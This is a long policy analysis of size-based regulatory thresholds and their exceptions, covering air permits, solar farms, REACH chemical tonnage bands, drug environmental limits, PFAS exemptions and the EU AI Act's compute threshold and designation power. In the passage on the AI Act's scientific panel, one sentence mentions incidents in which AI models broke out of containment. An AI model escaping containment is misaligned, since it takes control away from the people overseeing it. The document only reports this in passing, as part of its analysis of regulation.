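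Many operators accept limits that keep their plants below the major-source threshold. In 2019 the United States had 27,498 of these "synthetic minor" sources and 12,282 major ones, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Should Conduct More Oversight of Synthetic-Minor-Source Permitting* (2021). So more than two-thirds of the plants that could have been major sources had accepted limits. Some of the limits may put a plant far below the threshold, so this share does not measure how many plants bunch just under it. The law invites operators to cut their emissions in return for lighter duties, so the practice is not a loophole.

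*Size-Based Environmental Regulation* (Ozaltun, Shapiro and Walker, 2025), a set of preliminary slides, also provides direct evidence of bunching. It covers permits for 46,348 plants in nine states, with about half the records from Illinois, and shows that plants clustered below the thresholds of 10, 25 and 100 tons. In their model of the 100-ton threshold, it doesn't pay to run a plant with potential emissions of between 100 and about 124 tons, so an operator either stays at the threshold or goes well past it. Inspectors also scrutinize major sources more closely, which gives operators another reason to stay small.

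Bunching in *potential* emissions may not mean less pollution, however, because plants near the threshold actually emitted only about a fifth of their potential. For example, a plant that could emit 120 tons might emit only 20 because it never runs at night. If its operator promises not to run it at night, its potential might drop to 95 tons. It would still emit 20 tons, but that would now be 21% of its potential instead of 17%. In the slides, plants within 20 tons of the threshold emitted between about 18% and 22% of their potential, so some of the reductions in potential emissions could be of this kind.

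A limit written into a permit can also fail in practice. The Inspector General's auditors read 30 permits for 16 natural gas sites in Colorado and Oklahoma, and 23 of the permits did not fully follow EPA guidance on setting limits that inspectors can check. Of the 523 limits in them, 96 lacked the documents needed to verify the figures. For 55, the permit didn't require enough monitoring to show that the pollution controls worked as well as the operator assumed. The auditors chose this industry because it has many synthetic minor sources, so other industries may do better.

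Whether a plant falls below the threshold can depend on how well its burner is assumed to work. If the burner destroys 95% of 1,000 tons of fumes, 50 tons escape and the plant is well below the threshold, but if it destroys only 85%, 150 tons escape and the plant should have been classified as a major source. In 20 cases the permits assumed 95% or better without supporting evidence.

Plants that make wood pellets for fuel had worse problems. The Environmental Integrity Project, a campaign group whose findings the auditors summarise, studied 21 of them in 2018. Seven emitted more than their permits allowed, and another four had permits that didn't require the necessary pollution controls. Many permits required emissions below 249 tons, just under the 250-ton threshold of one federal programme, but didn't limit production. A court had ruled in 1988 that inspectors can't enforce such blanket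 limits in practice. After further testing, Louisiana told two plants to get major-source permits.

To watch the plants most likely to be over the threshold, the EPA expects state and local agencies to list synthetic minor sources with at least 80% of a major source's potential emissions, and to inspect them every five years. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Did Not Ensure that Two of the Largest Air Oversight Agencies…* (2024) found that the agencies for Texas and the Los Angeles area had not identified any. Its auditors found 18 likely cases in Texas and 109 in California. Inspectors had not visited 11 of the Texas plants or 27 of the California plants over periods of six years.

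### The missing solar farms

The clearest gap in project sizes just above a threshold is in England, where solar farms above 50 megawatts (MW) needed consent from a government minister instead of the local council. Solar Energy UK, the industry's trade association, counted 174 farms of 49.9 MW, built or planned, and no proposals between 50 and 99.9 MW. The count of zero may be slightly too low, since at least one 98 MW scheme started in the national procedure, though perhaps at a different size.

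Frankham X Alpaca Communications' *6 months on*, written by planning consultants, estimates that the national procedure usually took three to four and a half years, compared with 12 to 18 months for a local application that succeeded first time. For a farm just over 50 MW, the national procedure typically cost between £750,000 and £2 million. Developers therefore had little reason to go slightly over the threshold, and those who exceeded it tended to build much bigger farms to justify the expense. If the grid operator offered a 75 MW connection, a developer might build only 50 MW and leave a third of the connection unused.

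Better solar panels made the threshold stricter over time, because the same field could produce more power. In Hansard's *Infrastructure Planning (Onshore Wind and Solar Generation) Order 2025* (2025), Lord Hunt, the energy minister, told the House of Lords that developers were artificially capping their projects and using sites and grid connections inefficiently. After the government raised the limit to 100 MW, projects seem to have clustered just below the new limit instead. Of seven early schemes that the consultants list between 50 and 100 MW, five are at 98 MW or more. However, the sample is small, and some developers may have aimed for about 100 MW simply because it is a round number.

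Some farms of 49.9 MW may be larger than they look. In the Planning Inspectorate's *General Advice 00312*, an enquirer asked about an application for a 49 MW farm with 205,656 panels. The panels would exceed 50 MW in total if each produced more than about 243 watts, which is not much for a panel of 1.66 square metres. But national policy, as quoted in the Planning Inspectorate's *Advice to Mr Grubb*, later settled on measuring capacity at the inverters, the devices that convert the panels' output for the grid. A developer can install more panels than the inverters can fully use and stay below the threshold. The neighbours see the panels, though, and the panels take up the land. (Splitting was another possibility: in 2022 one agent applied for two 49.9 MW farms side by side, as a worried council told the Planning Inspectorate.)

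A study of bunching just below a threshold can miss projects that people abandon because of it. In Italy, solar plants above 20 kilowatts needed a long list of permits until some regions simplified the procedure between 2009 and 2013. *Unburdening regulation* (Daniele, Pasquini and colleagues, 2023) compared towns on either side of regional borders before and after these reforms. New capacity in plants of 20 to 200 kilowatts rose by 29 percentage points, or about 12 MW a quarter, without displacing smaller plants or plants in neighbouring regions. Before the reforms, then, some investors had responded to the threshold by not building at all, rather than by building a smaller plant.

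### Looking for bunching in chemicals and AI

A researcher would need exact tonnages to test for bunching under REACH, because a firm in the 10–100 tonne band may make 12 tonnes or 99. ECHA already asks for yearly volumes when a firm moves down a band. If it had similar figures from all registrants, it could compare the number of firms just below 100 tonnes with the number just above. It would have to allow for clustering at round numbers, as Sneeringer and Key did for barns. The BASF appeals show that firms sometimes move down a band after ECHA asks for tests, but these few disputed cases can't show how common this is.

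No published study appears to have tested whether AI models bunch below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. In Epoch AI's 2025 list, six of the 33 models have estimated training compute between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 operations, where a gap should appear if developers were limiting compute to stay below the threshold. The lack of a gap is only weak evidence that they weren't, since five of the six models came out before the AI Act entered into force in August 2024. A few models are known to be just below the threshold, such as Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, at 7.9 × 10^24, and Meta's video generator Movie Gen, but they are far too few to count as a surplus.

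Many of the estimates are also too rough to show whether firms size their models to stay below the threshold. Epoch AI's benchmark method put Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, but the true figure is just over half that and falls below it. If the farm census had been that inaccurate, Sneeringer and Key could hardly have found a break at 2,500 pigs.

A researcher with better figures could use the forecast by Kumar and Manning as the smooth curve, because its assumed mix of model sizes comes mostly from before any compute threshold existed. But the forecast's range is so wide that the total could easily fall inside it even if a dozen developers had stopped just short of the threshold.

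The European Commission's AI Office is much better placed than outsiders to see whether firms keep their models below the threshold. Providers tell it when a model meets the criteria for systemic risk, while the summary they must publish covers only the content they used for training, as the law firm Steptoe explains. Providers of models below the threshold must keep technical documentation, including the compute they used, and the AI Office can ask to see it. Free and open-source models below the threshold are largely exempt, but their developers often publish the number of parameters and the amount of training text, which anyone can use to calculate the compute.

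The AI Office could therefore list every model between, say, 8 × 10^24 and 10^25 operations, much as the EPA wants to do for plants at 80% of its threshold. The figures would still be slightly imprecise, because the Commission allows a 30% margin.

The developers most likely to appear on such a list are those who planned to go slightly over the threshold. A developer planning a model with 5 × 10^25 operations would have to give up four-fifths of the training run to avoid the EU's extra duties, and would probably rather pay for the evaluations, but one planning 1.1 × 10^25 could trim a tenth and hardly notice the difference. A regulator could therefore learn about second-tier developers from bunching at 10^25, but very little about the leading companies, whose largest models are far above it.

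### Avoidance or ordinary efficiency

Even with exact figures, we couldn't tell why a particular model used less compute. A pig farmer normally wants more pigs, so a farm that stops at 2,499 looks suspicious, but AI developers want to save compute whatever the law says, as Ball argued in Hyperdimensional. His essay mentions a training method called Sophia that might cut compute by as much as 10%. A 10% cut would bring a planned run of 1.1 × 10^25 operations down to 9.9 × 10^24, just below the AI Act's threshold, even if the developer had never considered the law. The law firm Pinsent Masons expects the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for training capable models cheaply, to encourage others to look for similar savings.

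With enough models, the distribution of training compute would help distinguish avoidance of the threshold from ordinary savings, which make all training runs somewhat smaller and give developers no particular reason to stop between 9 × 10^24 and 10^25. A cluster in that range with a gap above it would suggest that some developers were avoiding the threshold, especially if it appeared only after the duties began in August 2025 and only among models on sale in the EU. It would not show which developers were doing so.

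For safety, the motive matters less than what happens to the model. Suppose a developer planned to use 1.2 × 10^25 operations, including 3 × 10^24 to generate synthetic training data, and wants to report 9 × 10^24 instead:

| What the developer changes | Compute that counts | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a quarter less compute with the same methods | 9 × 10^24 | Lower |
| Adopts a method that is a third more efficient | 9 × 10^24 | About the same |
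| Makes its synthetic data public, so that generating it doesn't count | 9 × 10^24 | Exactly the same |

Only the first change makes the model less dangerous. The second saves electricity and money but does not reduce the risk, and the third amounts to a promise not to do something the developer wasn't doing anyway. The first is also the only one that leaves the developer with a weaker model to sell, so a developer who wants to stay below the threshold will probably try the other two first.

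## How to catch dangerous cases below the threshold

A model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations can be more dangerous than one trained with 1.2 × 10^25, just as two tonnes of one chemical can do more harm than 200 tonnes of another. A regulator could lower the threshold to catch such cases, but most of the extra tests would find nothing. The older regimes have more often kept their thresholds and added exceptions for small cases that look dangerous for other reasons, such as a molecule's structure, the way a drug works or the proposed building site.

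### Predicting toxicity before asking for tests

REACH uses warning signs in this way for existing substances in its lowest band, from 1 to 10 tonnes a year. reachonline.eu's *Annex III* gives two criteria, and a firm must supply the basic toxicity data if its substance meets either. The first covers substances that probably cause cancer, damage genes or harm reproduction, and those that probably persist in the environment, build up in living things and poison them. It applies even if the substance never leaves one factory. The second covers substances with any hazard that EU labelling law recognises, but only if they are widely used, so a mild skin irritant needs the tests only if it goes into something like a household cleaner.

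A firm can check whether a substance meets the criteria without testing it. It can look up existing classifications and old studies, or use a computer model that predicts toxicity by comparing the molecule's structure with those of molecules already tested in laboratories. These models, called QSARs, are least reliable for a molecule unlike any in their data. Under reachonline.eu's *Annex VII*, a substance that meets neither criterion needs no new toxicity tests.

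The examples below come from ECHA's *Steps to gather information for low tonnage substances* (2017):

| Substance, 1–10 tonnes a year | Signs of hazard | Use | New toxicity tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredient of a hobby glue | None | Consumers | No |
| Process chemical | None | Two industrial companies | No |
| Suspected carcinogen that the firm's own data clear | Disproved | Industrial only | No |
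| Substance that resembles a hazardous one | Yes | In a consumer article | Yes, for any missing data |

Firms found this check harder than it looks in the table. ECHA acknowledged that showing a substance is unlikely to meet the criteria takes a lot of resources and expertise, which was awkward because the exception was meant to save small firms money. So ECHA ran a set of prediction models, searched public databases, and in May 2016 published an inventory of suspect substances, with 64,899 entries according to OHS Online's *ECHA Publishes Annex III Inventory* (2016). A firm can still dispute its substance's listing, but it must give its reasons in the dossier. Because the inventory is not exhaustive, firms must also check substances that are not on it.

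The inventory flagged nearly half of the roughly 143,000 existing substances that firms had told ECHA they might register, which isn't very selective. But the flag triggers only the cheapest set of toxicity tests, and a firm that submits the full set of results pays no registration fee.

Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of how many toxic substances the criteria miss. The number can't be estimated from the registrations, because they contain no new toxicity data on the substances that pass. A regulator could estimate it by testing a random sample of those substances. If it tested 200 and found two that were dangerous, it could estimate that about 1% of the substances that pass are dangerous, and be fairly confident that the share is below 4%.

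### Drugs that harm fish below the exposure limit

EU medicines law uses an estimate of exposure instead of tonnage. A company that wants to sell a new drug has to predict how much of it will reach rivers after patients excrete it. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the environmental risk assessment of medicinal products for human use* (2024), which took effect on 1 September 2024 and replaced a version from 2006, gives the formula:

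concentration in rivers = (daily dose × share of people taking the drug) / (wastewater per person × dilution)

The default values are 1% of the population, 200 litres of wastewater per person per day and a tenfold dilution. The formula assumes that patients break down none of the drug and that sewage works remove none of it, which tends to make the estimate too high. If the result is at least 0.01 micrograms per litre, the company must study what happens to the drug in the environment and test it on algae, water fleas and fish. With the default values, a drug reaches this limit at a dose of 2 milligrams a day. A company may replace the 1% with a lower figure if the disease is rare. For instance, a drug taken at 20 milligrams a day for a disease that affects 5 people in 10,000 would reach half the limit.

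Ethinylestradiol, the synthetic oestrogen in most contraceptive pills, falls far below this limit. A typical pill contains about 0.03 milligrams, which gives a predicted concentration of 0.15 nanograms per litre, about one sixty-seventh of the limit. Even if 5% of the population took it every day, the predicted concentration would be only 0.75 nanograms per litre.

Fish are extremely sensitive to ethinylestradiol. Karen Kidd and colleagues added it to a Canadian lake over three summers at 5 to 6 nanograms per litre, about half the European limit. They reported in 2007 that male minnows had become feminised and that the minnow population had almost died out. Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt (2025), lists a no-effect level for fish of 0.0016 nanograms per litre, about a ninetieth of the concentration the formula predicts. The agency credits this figure to work on EU water law,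 so it may include a safety margin on top of the experimental results.

The guideline therefore requires companies to test hormone-active drugs and most antiparasitic drugs, whatever their predicted concentration. A drug counts as hormone-active if it is supposed to act on the hormone system, as a contraceptive does. It can also count if there is evidence of unintended effects, such as strong binding to a hormone receptor in the laboratory or damage to the reproductive organs of test animals. The company already has much of this evidence because it had to study the drug's safety for patients, so applying the exception takes little extra work.

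The Umweltbundesamt's figures also show how much hormone-active drugs differ:

| Drug | Level for effects on fish (nanograms per litre) | Compared with the limit of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethinylestradiol | No effect at 0.0016 | Far below |
| Levonorgestrel | No-effect level below 1 | Below |
| Dienogest | No effect at 3.5 | Below |
| Drospirenone | Lowest observed effect at 230 | Above |
| Dexamethasone | No effect at 10,500 | Far above |

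The ordinary limit would probably have been strict enough for dexamethasone, a steroid used against inflammation. A category that officials can apply without knowing in advance which drugs need testing will lead to some unnecessary tests.

A drug may also need closer study because it could build up in living things. Companies must measure how much more readily the drug dissolves in octanol, an oily liquid, than in water. If the ratio is above about 30,000 to 1, they must investigate the drug's persistence, accumulation and toxicity, again regardless of the predicted exposure.

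Testing can miss a dangerous drug if it doesn't measure the harm that the drug causes. The standard fish test covers only early life, so it can miss a drug that prevents fish from maturing sexually. For drugs that mimic oestrogen, the European Medicines Agency recommends a test over the whole life cycle. But the consequences of a bad result are fairly weak. The company has to discuss precautions and put the risk in the product information, but under current rules an environmental risk should not be a reason to refuse the drug.

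An exception for a category of drug also works only if scientists already understand the danger. Diclofenac, a common painkiller, killed most of South Asia's vultures after farmers began giving it to cattle. Veterinary uses have separate rules, but diclofenac would not have been on any list of hormone-active drugs. The guideline encourages companies to ask for advice if they suspect some other unusual form of toxicity, but this doesn't catch dangers they don't suspect.

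### Small projects in sensitive places

Much of the danger from a building project comes from its location, which a threshold based on size alone ignores. Irish law used to require an environmental assessment for peat extraction only if it covered at least 50 hectares, and for new forests only if they covered at least a set area, which was 70 hectares by the late 1990s. The Court of Justice rejected these thresholds, among others, in 1999.

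At the time of *Commission v Ireland*, no Irish peat project had ever had an impact assessment, even though small-scale extraction had become mechanised and much more intensive and the country was steadily losing valuable bogs. In the Burren, an area of bare limestone with rare plants, farmers clearing land for pasture had destroyed limestone pavement and archaeological remains, also without any assessment. Different developers could plant adjacent forests, each below the threshold, without anyone having to consider their combined effect.

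The Court found that a member state exceeds its discretion if it sets thresholds by size alone and ignores the nature, location and combined effects of projects. In a 1996 case about Dutch dykes, the Court had already ruled that a member state may exempt a class of projects in advance only if the class, viewed as a whole, is unlikely to have significant effects. This is a demanding test for any threshold, because the regulator has to know more about the cases it exempts than their size.

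One solution is to remove the lower limit in places where small projects do the most damage. England does this in its "sensitive areas", such as national parks, World Heritage Sites and sites that the government protects for their wildlife. Any project of a listed type needs an individual examination there, however small it is. It may still not need a full assessment, so the exception delays harmless projects only briefly.

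A boundary on a map is easy to check, but a quarry just outside a protected wetland could still drain the water from under it. England's rules let the minister require an assessment for a project below the limits, which helps if somebody tells the minister about the quarry.

Officials who examine projects individually can take account of such things, but the process is slower and less consistent. Since the 2014 amendment to the EU directive, developers have had to supply a standard set of information for these examinations. The authority must normally decide within 90 days and give its main reasons, whether or not it requires an assessment. Neighbours and environmental groups can use the published reasons to challenge a decision, and other officials can follow them in later cases. Two councils may still treat similar housing estates differently, though fixed criteria don't guarantee consistency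 either, as the Brazilian quarry showed.

### The low-volume exemption and PFAS

American chemicals law gives officials a say over each small case before production starts, but its record shows the limits of this approach. A firm that wants to make a new chemical normally has to notify the EPA, which has 90 days to review it. Since 1985, firms that plan to make only a little have been able to apply for a low-volume exemption, which the EPA reviews in 30 days. The EPA raised the limit for this exemption from 1,000 to 10,000 kilograms a year in 1995. REACH starts to require a chemical safety report at the same level, 10 tonnes a year.

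The EPA could refuse an exemption if it thought the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, but it granted more than 600 exemptions for PFAS, the "forever chemicals" used in non-stick pans and stain-resistant fabrics. Legal Planet's *Everywhere and Forever All at Once* describes PFAS as a family of about 15,000 substances known for persisting in the environment. Some are linked to cancer and immune system damage.

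Yearly volume is a particularly bad proxy for exposure to a substance that doesn't break down. If a firm releases 5 tonnes a year of a solvent that disappears within weeks, the amount in the environment never gets much above half a tonne. If it releases 5 tonnes a year of a PFAS for 20 years, there may be 100 tonnes in the environment, even though the firm stayed well below the limit every year. Six hundred exemptions would together allow 6,000 tonnes of PFAS a year if every firm used its full allowance, though many probably made much less.

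Still, the exemption isn't the main reason PFAS are in about half of America's tap water. The 1976 US chemicals law treated substances already on the market as safe and required no tests of them. According to Legal Planet, these included PFAS and some 65,000 other chemicals. Some of the PFAS that firms made in the largest amounts therefore never needed an exemption.

In April 2021 the EPA announced that it expected to refuse new low-volume exemptions for PFAS, partly because 30 days was too short to review such complex and persistent chemicals. It also asked firms to give up existing exemptions voluntarily. In December 2024 it finalised a rule, effective the following month, that made PFAS ineligible for the low-volume exemption and for a related one for chemicals with low releases and exposures, so new PFAS had to go through the full review. The rule didn't cancel exemptions the EPA had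 already granted.

The EPA had the power to refuse each of those applications from the start. But its staff had only 30 days and little data, and had to review each small volume separately, so they approved most of the applications. The rule for the whole family needed only a definition based on chemical structure, and a chemist can check in minutes whether a substance fits it.

### The power to designate smaller AI models

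The EU AI Act relies on individual decisions by the European Commission, known as *designation*, for models below its threshold of 10^25 operations. Under Article 51, in the text on ai-act-law.eu, the model's capabilities or impact must be equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities. The Commission has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which could pick out several kinds of model:

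| Criterion in Annex XIII | Smaller model it might catch |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters, and quality or size of the training data | One trained on unusually good data |
| Training compute, or its cost, time or energy use | One just below 10^25 operations |
| Types of input and output, such as biological sequences | A chatbot that can also design proteins |
| Benchmark results, adaptability, autonomy and access to tools | An agent that can break into computer systems |
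| Business users, with high impact presumed from 10,000 in the EU | One built into many companies' products |
| Registered end-users | A popular but unremarkable chatbot |

The Act does not weight these criteria. A recital in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* calls for an "overall assessment", so a model could be designated for meeting one criterion very strongly, or not designated despite meeting several. The European Commission says in its answers to common questions that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

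The AI Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can prompt a designation with a "qualified alert". Article 90 requires the panel to describe the facts and give its reasons, but the Commission doesn't have to follow the alert. The experts were appointed only in June 2026, ten months after the duties for general-purpose models began. They met in person for the first time on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. By then they had contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models broke out of containment. They had also begun planning work on evaluations and on risks including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

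It is unclear whether the Commission has designated any model. The European Commission's *Article 52* (text as of July 2026) requires it to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secrets, but no official notice of a designation appears to be public as of early December 2026. The Commission's account of the November meeting mentions its first enforcement actions but no designation or qualified alert. The panel has therefore probably not issued an alert, but the omission is weaker evidence that the Commission has not designated a model, because it can do so without the panel.

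The Commission doesn't seem to have been in a hurry with the rules on the criteria for designation. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that an internal document had given them lower priority.

### Models that nobody has to report

A practical weakness of the designation power is that the Commission has to find the model first. Providers of models below the threshold aren't expected to notify the Commission or follow the safety duties unless it designates their model, according to its answers to common questions.

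The Act could support a stricter reading. Because compute only creates a presumption of high-impact capabilities, a small model that matched the best models on every benchmark might belong in the systemic-risk class without any decision by the Commission. The Commission's approach is much easier for providers to follow, but it leaves the people who know most about a small model with no duty to tell anyone if it is dangerous.

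Under Annex III of REACH, a firm with 3 tonnes of a substance must check it for warning signs and must provide toxicity data unless it can justify leaving them out. If the firm gets this wrong, an inspector can ask to see its reasoning. An AI company that never considers whether its small model is dangerous has no reasoning for an inspector to review.

Designation also can't cover specialised models, because it applies only to general-purpose ones. The Commission normally takes these to be models that were trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, images or video. A model that was trained only on DNA and can only design viruses would probably fall outside this part of the Act. President Biden's revoked executive order covered such models by setting a lower threshold for biological data, much as the medicines rules single out hormones. No compute threshold now in force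 covers them. California's SB 53 doesn't let officials add individual models below its threshold.

### What discretion costs

Developers dislike a power like this because they can't predict when the Commission will use it. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the AI Act turns systemic risk into a flexible legal category and makes uncertainty permanent instead of resolving it. A company planning a model with 5 × 10^24 operations knows it is below the threshold, but it can't tell investors whether good benchmark results or a million users will bring it the same duties as a much larger company.

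A mistaken designation also takes time to undo. The provider can ask for a reassessment only after six months, and only for reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission refuses, the provider has to wait another six months to ask again. The burden of designation is relatively heavier for a small model. Scaling down Heim and Koessler's estimate gives a computing cost of roughly $700,000 for a run of 10^24 operations, so a serious set of evaluations could cost as much as the training.

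Examining models individually also takes staff. Going by Epoch AI's 2025 counts, the Commission might have to consider about 290 models trained with between 10^23 and 10^25 operations. If an official spent two weeks on each, the work would occupy about 13 people for a year. That is more than a third of the 36-person evaluation unit that Stan described, and the unit would still have to evaluate the larger models. In practice it would look at a handful of small models, probably those already in the news.

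When regulators decide case by case, who bears the risk of delay depends on the regime. A developer can't start a building project until the council has decided whether it needs an assessment, and an American chemical firm has to wait for its exemption, so the public is safe in the meantime. An AI company below the threshold can release its model first, and the Commission may not notice the danger until months later. If the company has published the weights, anyone may have downloaded them by then, and designating the model won't recover those copies.

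For that reason, discretion is a poor main defence against the worst risks from small models. It is better suited to harms that grow with use, such as biased answers from a popular chatbot, because people can observe the harm as the number of users rises, and a decision after a few months can still prevent most of it. An unnecessary designation would be a nuisance for the company, but a regulator with so few staff is much more likely to designate too few models than too many.

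### A checklist for developers

For dangers that experts already recognise, a short list of warning signs would catch more models with less work for officials. The developer of a model trained with between, say, 10^24 and 10^25 operations could answer a few questions before release. Was the model trained on data about dangerous pathogens? Can it run software and work on its own for hours? Was it trained on the answers of a model in the systemic-risk class? How does it score on a few standard tests of hacking and biology? The developer already knows most of the answers, just as a drug company already knows whether its product acts on hormones when it has to report this.

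A worrying answer would lead to a short test for that danger, and the full duties would apply only if the test found evidence of it. The questions would need updating, and some would flag far too many models. As of December 2026, most leading models can use tools, so asking only whether a model can do so would be about as unselective as ECHA's inventory. It would be better to ask how long the model can work without help, provided developers all measured this the same way.

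Developers could also lie, or persuade themselves that a worrying answer didn't matter. They should at least have to keep a record of their reasoning, as firms do under Annex III, so that the Commission could check some of the answers later. The Commission could then reserve designation for models that the questions miss, either because the danger is unfamiliar or because the model turns out to be far more capable than its developer thought.

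The Commission could look for dangerous models that the threshold and checklist miss by evaluating a small random sample of models below the threshold each year, including ones nobody suspects. Twenty short evaluations would be too few to measure precisely how common a rare danger is. But if two of the twenty models turned out to be dangerous, that would be strong evidence that the threshold and checklist were missing many dangerous models.

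## How a case moves from one stage of testing to the next

Regulators usually start with a cheap test for the cases they pick out and move on to more expensive tests only if they have a reason, such as higher sales, a worrying result or an official's view that a project could do serious damage.

When a case moves to the next test only if the previous one flags it, every stage misses some dangerous cases. Suppose 100 dangerous substances enter a series of three tests, which detect 90%, 90% and 80% of the dangerous substances that reach them. The first test flags 90 substances, the second flags 81 of those, and the third flags about 65 of the 81. Used alone, the third test would have flagged 80. Substances cleared by an early test are not tested again, so the early tests should be the ones that flag substances easily.

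### One substance at 8, 12, 120 and 1,200 tonnes

Under REACH, a substance moves up because its volume grows, whatever the earlier tests found. Suppose a firm launches a new solvent at 8 tonnes a year and sales grow over a decade to 1,200 tonnes:

| Yearly volume | Main tests added | Who decides on a new test |
|---|---|---|
| 8 tonnes (Annex VII) | Skin and eye irritation, skin allergy, gene damage in bacteria, a single oral dose in rats, water fleas, algae, breakdown in the environment | The firm |
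| 12 tonnes (Annex VIII) | A 28-day study in rats, a short study of reproduction, gene damage in mammalian cells, a short test on fish | The firm |
| 120 tonnes (Annex IX) | A 90-day study in rats, effects on unborn young, longer tests on fish and water fleas, build-up in fish | ECHA, after a testing proposal |
| 1,200 tonnes (Annex X) | A longer reproduction study that follows the offspring, effects on unborn young in a second species, sometimes a cancer study | ECHA, after a testing proposal |

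The firm doesn't always have to run every test in the table. reachonline.eu's *ANNEX VI* requires it to collect existing information on the substance first, and allows testing on vertebrate animals only as a last resort. For instance, if the firm already has a reliable 90-day study, it can skip the 28-day one.

Earlier results also affect which tests are required. If a test on cells suggests that the solvent damages genes, the firm may have to follow up with a test on animals. At 1,200 tonnes, under the older text in reachonline.eu's *ANNEX X*, a cancer study may be required only if the solvent is widely used or exposure is long-term, and an earlier study found a warning sign such as abnormal tissue growth. A bad enough result can also make further testing unnecessary. A firm that knows its substance causes cancer by damaging genes, and already controls the risk, doesn't have to study its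 effects on reproduction.

At 12 tonnes the firm also has to write a chemical safety report, starting with an assessment of the solvent's hazards. If the solvent turns out to be hazardous, or to persist and build up in living things, the firm must also estimate people's exposure in each use and show that the risks are under control. Otherwise it can stop after the hazard assessment.

*Information requirements for the technical dossier for registration*, a guide from CNRS, France's national research organisation, explains that from 100 tonnes the firm must submit a timetable with its testing proposal. If a test would use vertebrate animals, ECHA publishes the proposal and gives anyone 45 days to send in data that would make the test unnecessary. ECHA then drafts a decision, on which the firm and the member states can comment. It may approve, change or refuse the test, or add another. If the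 member states can't agree, the European Commission decides.

This procedure spares some animals, but it takes time. ECHA has 180 days to draft a decision on a new substance. For existing substances the law allowed far longer, so a firm that registered one by mid-2013 might have waited until June 2016 just for the draft. The firm can go on selling the substance while it waits, but it must record in its chemical safety report the interim precautions it has taken and those it recommends to customers.

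A solvent whose sales level off at 90 tonnes may never undergo a 90-day study, however toxic it is. REACH partly addresses this by requiring some tests earlier than usual when exposure or previous results warrant them. The AI Act has no further tiers above 10^25 operations. The same duties apply to a model trained with 10^27 operations as to one trained with 2 × 10^25, so any further stages of testing have to come from the evaluations themselves.

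### The endocrine program

In 1996 Congress told the EPA to test all pesticide chemicals for effects on human hormones. Some chemicals mimic or block hormones, and even a small disturbance can do lasting damage at sensitive times such as pregnancy. In 1998 the EPA set up the Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program, which covers effects on wildlife as well as people. It applies to about 10,000 chemicals, including some that aren't pesticides.

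In the EPA's endocrine disruptor programme, a chemical moves up a tier because of its test results rather than its volume. Tier 1 consists of 11 tests, six on living animals and five on cells or other biological material, which show whether a chemical can interact with the oestrogen, androgen or thyroid systems. Such an interaction isn't necessarily harmful, so Tier 2 tests check for harm and measure the dose at which it occurs. According to the EPA's *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program (EDSP); Near-Term Strategies for Implementation* (2023), the agency considers the Tier 1 results alongside other evidence, then either recommends more data or explains why it needs none.

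The first orders came 13 years after the law. The EPA's *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program; Tier 1 Screening Order Issuing Announcement* (2009) covered 67 chemicals, of which 15 later dropped out because firms stopped selling them or lost their registrations. In 2015 the EPA concluded that 18 of the remaining 52 needed Tier 2 tests.

Testing barely advanced over the next six years. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA’s Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Has Made Limited Progress in Assessing Pesticides* (2021) found that by early 2021 the agency had ordered no Tier 2 wildlife studies. It had ordered human-health studies for at most two pesticides and had received no data from them. The agency had also published a second list of 109 chemicals in 2013, more than two years late. It had ordered no Tier 1 tests on them, although Congress had asked for 25 orders a year.

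Staff and managers blamed a lack of support from the agency's previous leaders. One employee told the auditors that those leaders had told staff to act as if the program had lost its budget, although Congress was still funding it. In 2021 the program had $7.5 million and about four full-time staff. The number of registered pesticides had grown from 890 in 1999 to 1,315 in 2020, and the 52 chemicals with Tier 1 orders were equal to about 4% of the 2020 total.

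The EPA also reopened its decision on 17 pesticides for which its scientists had recommended wildlife studies. It reanalysed them with a new method that had not gone through public comment or outside scientific review, and its draft conclusion was that none of the 17 needed the studies. Because the EPA didn't apply the new method to the other 35 chemicals, the change could only reduce the number of tests. In 2011, before it judged the results, the agency had published rules for moving a chemical from Tier 1 to Tier 2. It did so to avoid the appearance of bias, but nothing required it to follow the rules.

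In October 2023 the EPA announced a plan to rebuild the program. The agency had adequate oestrogen and androgen data for 86 of 403 conventional pesticides. EPA (2023) sorted the other 317 using computer models that combine results from cell tests. Thirty pesticides showed hormone activity, 161 showed none, and 126 had not been through the models. The EPA gave pesticides without activity the lowest priority for testing. This is a reasonable way to ration tests, but the models can replace only four of the 11 Tier 1 tests and don't cover the thyroid.

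EPA (2025) reports that the agency demanded data on 24 of the high-priority pesticides between September and November 2024 and settled a lawsuit over the program in December. The manufacturers can supply the data, point to existing studies or ask for a waiver. The EPA's *Status of Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Data Call-In (DCI) Notices* lists deadlines in September and October 2028, 32 years after Congress passed the law. The EPA's *Status of Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Priority Group 2 and 3 Chemicals* shows that the agency had demanded data on only one of the 287 lower-priority pesticides by 31 March 2026. The agency intends to deal with most of them during their regular reviews, which happen every 15 years.

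Outside the program, the EPA used its ordinary powers to regulate 79 of 1,095 pesticides between 1999 and 2009 because of their hormone effects. But a registered pesticide stays on sale while the agency decides whether to test it further, so the manufacturer loses nothing from a delay. The auditors suggested that the EPA consider requiring Tier 1 data with every application to register a new pesticide. A manufacturer would then have a strong reason to finish the tests quickly, because it couldn't sell the product without the data.

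### Evidence of risk before a test

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which covers industrial chemicals, made it hard for the EPA to order even a first test. The agency had to issue a formal regulation and show that existing data were inadequate. It also had to find either that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that firms made a lot of it and people or the environment had substantial exposure. If firms made only modest amounts of a chemical, the EPA therefore needed some evidence of risk before it could require testing.

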